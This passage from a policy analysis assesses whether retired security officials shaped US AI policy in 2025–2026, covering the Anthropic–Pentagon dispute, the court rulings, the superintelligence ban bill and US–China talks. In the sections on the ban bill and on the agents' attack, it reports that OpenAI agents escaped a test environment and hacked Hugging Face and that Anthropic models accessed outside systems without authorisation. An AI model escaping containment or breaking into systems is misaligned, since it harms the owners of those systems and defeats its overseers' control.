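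The officers also wanted the country to do more to stabilise the climate, but they had much less success with this. The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions in 2009, but the Senate abandoned the effort in 2010 without voting on a bill, even though Obama supported the legislation and his party controlled both chambers. The board continued its work, and Goodman (2014), in *The Cost of Inaction*, told a Senate committee that it had grown to 16 admirals and generals. That year, the country still had no general climate law.

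The officers therefore succeeded on the part of the subject they knew best. They had spent their careers on military planning, not climate science. A limit on emissions would have affected power stations, factories and household bills, on which a retired admiral has no particular authority. The survey experiments on military climate messages found a similar gap between concern and support for policies.

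### What success depended on

The table lists four conditions that might explain these results. The climate report has two entries because the officers got only one of their two requests.

| Campaign | Request | Decision due | President | Rival letter from retired officers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition statements, 1996 | Broad | No | Lukewarm | None known | A Senate hearing; no policy change clearly due to them |
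| Four statesmen's article, 2007 | Broad, with specific steps | No | Sympathetic from 2009 | None known | Obama adopted the goal; most steps stalled |
| Commanders' letter on New START, 2010 | Narrow | Yes | Sympathetic | None known | Senate approved the treaty |
| Letter for the Iran agreement, 2015 | Narrow | Yes | Sympathetic | Yes | Agreement survived until 2018 |
| Letter against the Iran agreement, 2015 | Narrow | Yes | Opposed | Yes | Congress did not block the agreement |
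| Climate report: military planning | Narrow | Yes, the yearly defence bill | Partly sympathetic | None known | Congress made it law |
| Climate report: stabilising the climate | Broad | Yes, from 2009 | Sympathetic from 2009 | None known | Climate legislation failed in 2010 |

A scheduled decision gives legislators something definite to do, but the Iran letters show that it helps opponents as much as supporters. The Iran agreement survived even though a rival letter opposed it, and the 1996 statement failed without facing one. A rival letter's main effect is probably to cancel any influence the original had.

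A sympathetic president looks more important. Obama took up nuclear abolition after Clinton had shown little interest in it, and the Iran agreement lasted until a hostile president took office. Yet Obama's support was not enough to pass a climate law. Because he was president for the Prague speech, the New START vote, the climate bill and the Iran agreement, it is hard to tell from these cases whether the effect came from having a sympathetic president or from having Obama in particular.

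The narrow requests did best. A fair comparison leaves out the Iran letters, because they asked for opposite things and one side was bound to get its way even if nobody in Congress read either letter. Of the remaining five requests, both narrow ones succeeded and none of the three broad ones was met in full. But two successes distributed at random among five requests would both land on the narrow ones one time in ten, so this pattern could easily be luck.

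There are only five campaigns here, counting the Iran letters as one, and their signatories overlap. Butler signed in 1996 and 2010, and Shultz and Nunn signed in 2007 and 2010. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. These campaigns are also among the better known, and including forgotten letters that achieved nothing would make the record look worse. Campaigners may also choose narrow requests when they can see that a government is nearly ready to agree. In that case, the narrow request would be a sign that success was already likely rather than the reason for it.

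With those limits, the October 2025 petition most resembles the 1996 statements. Mullen and Rice backed a broad demand that was not tied to a vote or treaty, under an administration that wants faster AI development. Butler and Goodpaster knew their subject more directly, because they had commanded the weapons they wanted to abolish.

Shanahan and Reiner's call for government to build its own capacity to test AI systems is closer to the climate board's advice on military planning. Congress could write the proposal into its annual defence bill, and legislators could vote for it even if they thought superintelligence was science fiction. Shanahan would also be speaking about work he once managed.

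## What has changed in AI policy, and how much the endorsers contributed

By December 2026 the United States still had no law against building superintelligence, and President Trump had promised to encourage it. Congress had come closer to limiting how the armed forces use AI, and the US government had opened talks on AI with China. Former security officials had publicly called for a ban, military limits and talks. They may deserve some credit for the progress on military limits and talks, but the fact that a decision followed an endorsement doesn't show that the endorsement influenced it.

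Three tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

- timing: whether the decision came after the endorsement
- citation: whether the people who made the decision named the endorsers as a reason
- rival causes: whether other pressures would probably have been enough on their own

Public citation is an unusually good test of whether an endorsement gave politicians cover, because a politician gets very little cover from Mullen's name unless she mentions it. A lack of citations is weak evidence about private advice, since politicians rarely credit lobbyists who persuade them in private.

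### Human control of nuclear weapons

Henry Kissinger probably came closest of the nuclear statesmen to influencing heads of government on AI. He met Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023. That October he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs, urging Joe Biden and Xi to discuss AI when they met in California the following month. The presidents did so, and their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

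The American half of the agreement was already official policy, so Kissinger cannot have persuaded Washington of the principle. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar pledge that summer. The timing fits with Kissinger having had some influence, and few private citizens could get a meeting with Xi. But at most, he helped make AI a subject for talks with China, which produced China's agreement a year after his death.

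Neither Biden nor Xi is known to have credited him. Biden's officials had their own reasons to want the pledge, and Xi gave up little by making it, since few leaders would want a machine to decide on nuclear war.

Some members of Congress had also acted before Kissinger went to Beijing. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a law to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons. Beyer, who signed the superintelligence petition two and a half years later, was therefore worried about AI well before Mullen and Rice signed it.

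According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee has since included a similar ban in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the armed forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to forbid in a separate bill.

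This ban matches the Pentagon's stated policy, and almost all the security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey agreed with the principle, so legislators did not need a retired general's support to make it respectable.

### The letter about Anthropic

The best case for the influence of former officials comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had little to do with superintelligence. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its Claude models were the first frontier AI models to run on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

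On 27 February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the military's supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* dates Hegseth's formal decision to 3 March. He designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work.

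Before Anthropic had received formal notice of the designation, more than two dozen former defence and intelligence officials, technology specialists and academics wrote to members of the House and Senate Armed Services committees, calling it an inappropriate use of executive authority. They also asked Congress for clear policies on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* names Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral, among the signatories. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, and Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, also signed, so the letter did not come only from security professionals.

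The letter made a narrow request to people who could act on it, like the requests that did best in earlier campaigns. About two weeks later Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee and a former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. The act would ban firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, using AI to spy on Americans, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*. The first two bans cover the subjects of the letter.

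Slotkin did not mention the letter when she announced the bill. She said Congress was behind in setting limits and that the country "must win the AI race against China". Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026) connects her bill to Anthropic's failed negotiations with the Pentagon. Those negotiations were front-page news and could easily have prompted the bill without the letter. In the same month, the House voted along party lines to reject an amendment by Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, that would have stopped federal agencies from punishing companies for limiting how customers use their products.

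### The Senate committee's rules

In June the Senate committee drafted a law on autonomous weapons that went further than any previous draft. Until then, the main rules were the Pentagon's own. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department has never clearly defined the phrase. Under the committee's draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The armed forces would have to record how each system selected its targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work under realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

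Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, had received the March letter. On 8 June he and Senator Chris Coons introduced a bill that supplied most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Reed is not known to have cited the former officials, and several other senators had proposed their own limits by then. The letter plausibly helped, especially by reassuring Republicans, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

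The signatories got only part of what they wanted. They had defended a prohibition on fully autonomous lethal weapons as a mainstream position, but the committee largely accepted the Pentagon's use of such weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

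Serving legislators with military experience may have mattered more than retired officers outside Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Mark Kelly with a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. Kelly, the retired Navy captain whom Hegseth censured in January, sits on the committee that drafted the defense bill and could write the text himself. The Arms Control Association says the committee used substantial parts of a bill he had introduced with a House colleague.

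None of this is law yet, and the final defence bill could still leave out the autonomous-weapons rules. By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected negotiators to settle the final text at the same time as defence spending (Defense Daily, *Kaine*).

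If they do, Reed may get another chance. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) puts Reed and Adam Smith in line to chair the two Armed Services committees from January. Smith also received the March letter.

### The court briefs

Former officials also tried to influence the courts. Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Twenty-two former military leaders and officials filed a brief supporting the company in San Francisco in March. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* names Hayden, two former Navy secretaries and two former Air Force secretaries, including Frank Kendall, among them.

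They argued mainly about government power. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, summarise their complaint that civilian leaders had misused national security authorities to take revenge on a company. They feared that technology firms would stop working with the Pentagon and that troops would end up with worse equipment. A person could agree with all of this without fearing advanced AI. Four months later, Kendall was publicly arguing for giving some military decisions to machines.

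Microsoft, employees of Google and OpenAI, and civil liberties groups filed briefs in addition to the former officials. Gold (2026), in *Former judges side with Anthropic and raise concerns*, reports another brief from nearly 150 retired judges.

On 27 August the San Francisco court set aside the designation made under one of the laws. The judge found that this law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not cover a company enforcing limits in good faith. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the court also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

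The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.
2. Training of this kind manipulates how the product works.
3. The law does not require a bad motive, so the company's good intentions do not matter.

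ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing national security tasks. The majority accepted current officials' judgement of what the military needs, the question on which retired officers had most to offer. The 22 former military leaders were less well placed than the 150 retired judges to help interpret the statutes.

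Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. A week later 17 former officials urged all the court's active judges to take the case. They included Susan Rice, former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, and Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The officials called the designation "pretextual" and warned that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

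They also argued in their brief that in a lawful process the Pentagon would have considered the specific risks of mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. This argument shows Rice's concerns about military AI much more clearly than her signature on the superintelligence petition did, although it is about how a government uses AI, not whether humans could lose control of it.

A Trump-aligned think tank backing the Pentagon has also used AI warnings. In November it asked the court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of its most advanced models, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

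When Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision. Morse expected it to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would therefore be weak evidence that Rice and her colleagues had persuaded anyone.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

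In early September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they released on 23 September. The bill is stricter than the October 2025 petition because its ban is permanent, while the petition would let scientists and the public lift the prohibition.

The bill may also cover more systems than most readers would expect. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance. A system about as capable as a person would therefore fall under the summary's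 definition but not necessarily the press release's.

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that did. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence did not use the former security officials to promote it. In their press release, they appeal to "scientists" and "experts" but name no general, admiral or former White House official. The supporters mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, work for AI companies. One is a safety researcher at OpenAI, and another is a software engineer at Google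 DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Sanders's office justified the bill by citing AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped controls or broken into outside systems.

This is fairly strong evidence that the endorsers did not make the bill easier to propose. Sponsors usually name their most respectable supporters in a press release, and Mullen and Rice had signed a public call for almost the same policy. Sanders may not have wanted help from the national security establishment, which many of his supporters distrust, but in that case the endorsements still did not give him political cover.

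Sanders argued that Trump and Xi could reach an agreement on AI because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached one on nuclear weapons. Arms-control advisers such as Wolfsthal make similar comparisons, but this one is so familiar that Sanders probably didn't need an adviser to suggest it.

The White House and the Republican leaders of Congress refused to consider anything like this. Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushed rules would make the US lose the race to China, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Vice President J.D. Vance thought the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes, and said they should stop if they were "building Frankenstein".

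At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump said "We will only encourage superintelligence". He was partly referring to the term itself, since he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* judged that he did not know the word had a specific meaning. But he also promised not to "stifle" the technology, which made the administration's support for it clear enough.

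Some people who worry about superintelligence also had reservations about the proposed ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with raising the subject but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The November elections improved the bill's prospects only slightly. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats. If Trump vetoed a ban, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat agreed, the sponsors would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican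 senators.

### Whether more politicians speak openly

As MIRI had hoped when it collected the blurbs, many more politicians were talking openly about superintelligence and loss of control by September 2026.

Casar gave the best evidence that fear of ridicule had kept some of them quiet. He told the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on 15 September, "I, too, have at points held back, for fear of sounding alarmist," according to Common Dreams. The scheduled speakers included Sanders, Beyer, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn. That month, House Democrats demanded that Johnson cancel a recess so Congress could pass AI rules, and the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models.

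So MIRI was right that politicians were holding back, but the endorsers probably weren't the reason they stopped. Mullen and Rice signed the petition in October 2025, and the surge came eleven months later, within weeks of alarming news about AI agents and a researcher's public resignation. Ten House members from both parties cited the agents' escapes when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. None of these politicians is known to have cited a former security official.

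The endorsements could still have made legislators more receptive. A senator who saw Mullen's name in 2025 might have found the subject less absurd when the incidents happened, without remembering why. Interviews with legislators' staff could test this. The Future of Life Institute may also have contributed more through its organising than through the famous names it recruited, because it held the conference where Casar and the others spoke.

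### Testing and access to models

Trump has taken some steps on AI safety, though they are much smaller than a ban. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary process for AI developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. *Converging Risks*, the report from Wolfsthal's former project, similarly recommends that agencies test companies' claims for themselves.

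The report came out only a month before Trump's order, so it probably had little influence on it. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had gone further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Shanahan and Reiner made their own case for independent testing in September 2026, too late to have affected Trump's order.

The government also used compulsion in June, but as an export control. On 12 June it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* notes. The directive did not stop Anthropic from building more powerful models. The officials who favour an international halt had not asked for this measure, although it fits the older security practice of denying technology to rivals.

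### China, the accord and the United Nations

After Xi visited the White House in late September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, similar to the hotlines that nuclear powers set up during the Cold War.

Kissinger had called for talks three years earlier, and Biden's officials had held some in 2024. But Trump is not known to have credited Kissinger or any living endorser. A swarm of AI agents had attacked a company over the internet that summer, which gave both governments an obvious reason to want a way to ask each other what was happening.

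Members of Congress were also calling for something close to arms control. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspection is the specialists' main subject, and they may have helped spread the idea, but there is no record of who gave it to Khanna.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an external auditor. Shanahan and Reiner had recommended something similar to outside auditing that month, but the companies had a more immediate source in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had already promised to bring in outside monitors. Because the accord is voluntary, it falls far short of the prohibition that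 Mullen and Rice supported.

Other governments made stronger statements. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states, about 11% of the UN's 193 members, that declared on 21 September that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. The Red Lines campaign, which Mary Robinson and other former leaders supported, had asked for agreed limits by the end of 2026. This declaration of principle is some progress towards that, but it does not set specific limits.

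Former leaders like Robinson have good access to governments and know how to approach them, so they may have helped. But on the day of the declaration, UN scientific advisers also warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the summer's attack. Two days later the Security Council heard from the heads of three AI companies: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked.

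### The agents' attack and the companies' appeals

These other causes were strong and came close together. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Politicians could now cite these incidents and no longer had to rely on forecasts about machines that nobody had built.

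Jacob Coxon's extinction warning followed in September, and The Week reports that one of his posts drew more than 172 million views. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

Connor Martin, a national security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called Amodei's essay the most immediate cause of the new attention to AI risk. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he also points to the Hugging Face attack and to warnings from the companies' own researchers. Security officials had been warning about AI for more than a year by then. Congress would probably have paid nearly as much attention that September if they had never spoken.

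National Review's editors distrusted Amodei's and Altman's appeals because established companies can benefit from rules that keep out competitors. Endorsers with no AI company to protect, such as the retired admiral Mullen, could have supported the warning without attracting that suspicion. Mullen had signed the petition, but he is not known to have used this opportunity to explain why.

Public opinion also put pressure on politicians. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or water. In an earlier AP-NORC poll, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year before. Neither figure measures fear of extinction, and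 neither pollster asked whether military figures had influenced respondents' views.

The claim that security figures made an arms race worse does no better on these tests. Trump and Johnson both talked about beating China, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said that if "killer robots" were inevitable, he would rather they were American. Official commissions had been making that argument since 2021, so the three politicians did not need Mullen or Wolfsthal for it, and none of the three is known to have cited either man.

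### Grading the contributions

The table grades each contribution as documented, plausible or unsupported. A contribution is documented if the endorsers are credited by someone who made the decision or in a record of how it was made. It is plausible if the decision followed a similar request that the endorsers had put to the people involved, and other causes do not fully explain the decision. Otherwise it is unsupported. None of the contributions is documented.

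| Outcome | State at the start of December 2026 | What the endorsers did | Main rival cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear use | Made in November 2024 | Kissinger met Xi and called for talks | American policy since 2022 | Plausible for the talks; unsupported for the principle |
| Ban on AI nuclear launches | In the Senate committee's draft; not law | Kissinger called for AI arms control | A bill that came before his appeal | Unsupported |
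| Slotkin's limits on military AI | Introduced in March 2026; not law | Wrote to the Armed Services committees | Publicity about the Anthropic dispute | Plausible |
| Senate rules on autonomous weapons | In the committee's draft; not law | Wrote to the Armed Services committees | The dispute, and senators' own bills | Plausible |
| Ruling for Anthropic in California | Made in August 2026 | Filed a brief | The wording of the law and many other briefs | Plausible |
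| Rehearing of Anthropic's case in Washington | No decision known by 20 November | Filed a brief | The court's record of reversing such rulings | Unsupported so far |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Not law; sponsors must reintroduce it in January | Signed the 2025 petition | Escaped agents and AI company staff | Unsupported |
| More politicians speak openly | Clear by September 2026 | Wrote blurbs and signed the petition | Escaped agents and AI company leaders | Plausible, but weak |
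| Voluntary government testing before release | Ordered in June 2026 | Recommended government testing | Biden's earlier and stricter order | Unsupported |
| White House accord with AI companies | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Recommended independent testing | Amodei's promise of outside monitors | Unsupported |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Kissinger called for talks in 2023 | The agents' attack and the earlier talks | Unsupported |
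| Declaration on human control by 22 countries | Adopted in September 2026 | Former leaders backed the Red Lines call | The agents' attack | Plausible |
| American commitment to racing China | Unchanged | Warned of a grave danger | Official commissions since 2021 | Unsupported |
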